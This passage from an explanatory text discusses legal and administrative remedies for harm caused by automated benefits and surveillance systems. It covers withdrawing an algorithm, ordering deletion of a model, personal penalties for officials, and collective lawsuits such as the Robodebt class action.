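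Withdrawing an automated system protects future claimants, though not always for long. Arkansas replaced its home care algorithm in 2019, but litigation continued until a settlement in 2023. In 2019, San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition, and in 2024 voters weakened the city's oversight of surveillance tools.

Courts and regulators can also order a company to delete a model so that it cannot keep benefiting from data it had no right to use. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Deleting only the data is a weaker remedy. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors requires it to destroy files of pirated books, but this does not by itself change a model that has already learned from such files. Deleting a model can also harm the people it is meant to help. If the benefits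 office erased its model, claimants with pending appeals could no longer show how it had scored them. A court could avoid this by ordering the office to stop using the model and leave a sealed copy with an auditor until the appeals end.

Personal penalties may deter officials who would not worry about a fine that taxpayers pay. But officials who fear punishment may hide mistakes, and investigators who compel them to speak may lose the chance to prosecute, as in Australia. Penalties are easier to defend for deception than for error, because an honest official can always avoid misleading an ombudsman but cannot avoid every mistake in a model.

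### Challenging together

Suppose each of the benefits model's 360 wrong flags stops a payment and costs the claimant $900. If a lawsuit costs $1,000, nobody gains by suing alone, but if the claimants share a $100,000 case, each pays about $278. In Idaho, 16 people represented the whole programme, most of whose participants could never have brought such a case themselves. By 2016 the court had awarded the lawyers for the 16 $400,234 in fees, or about $111 per participant.

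A group of claimants can also reveal patterns that a single claimant can't see. Someone who is wrongly flagged may put it down to bad luck, but the records of several hundred people can show that the model wrongly flags people born abroad twice as often as others. The applicants suing Workday rely on a shared question of this kind, about how a system treats a whole group.

Collective cases have costs of their own, which Robodebt illustrates:

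- **Other people take a share.** A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) shows that the applicants and their litigation funder, which finances lawsuits for a return, sought to reserve 403.55 million of the 475 million dollars for claimants. The funder has since appealed over its payout, as Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports.
- **Many people miss out.** Only about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement. They would receive between about 3,200 and 3,800 dollars each on average, depending on how much the funder and others take.
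- **A settlement can come too early.** The first one was reached before the public knew that officials had misled investigators.

Members of a group may also want different things. In Arkansas, the algorithm cut hours of care for nearly half of the recipients but increased them for some, who had reason to prefer it to the old method. A claimant who cannot pay this month's rent needs a quick appeal more than a share in a settlement years later.

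The office could reduce the need to choose by treating each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. If a claimant proves that the software recorded her form as late because the post room scanned it two days after it arrived, the office should check every form scanned that week. Other claimants affected by the same error would then get their money back without having to sue or even know about it.
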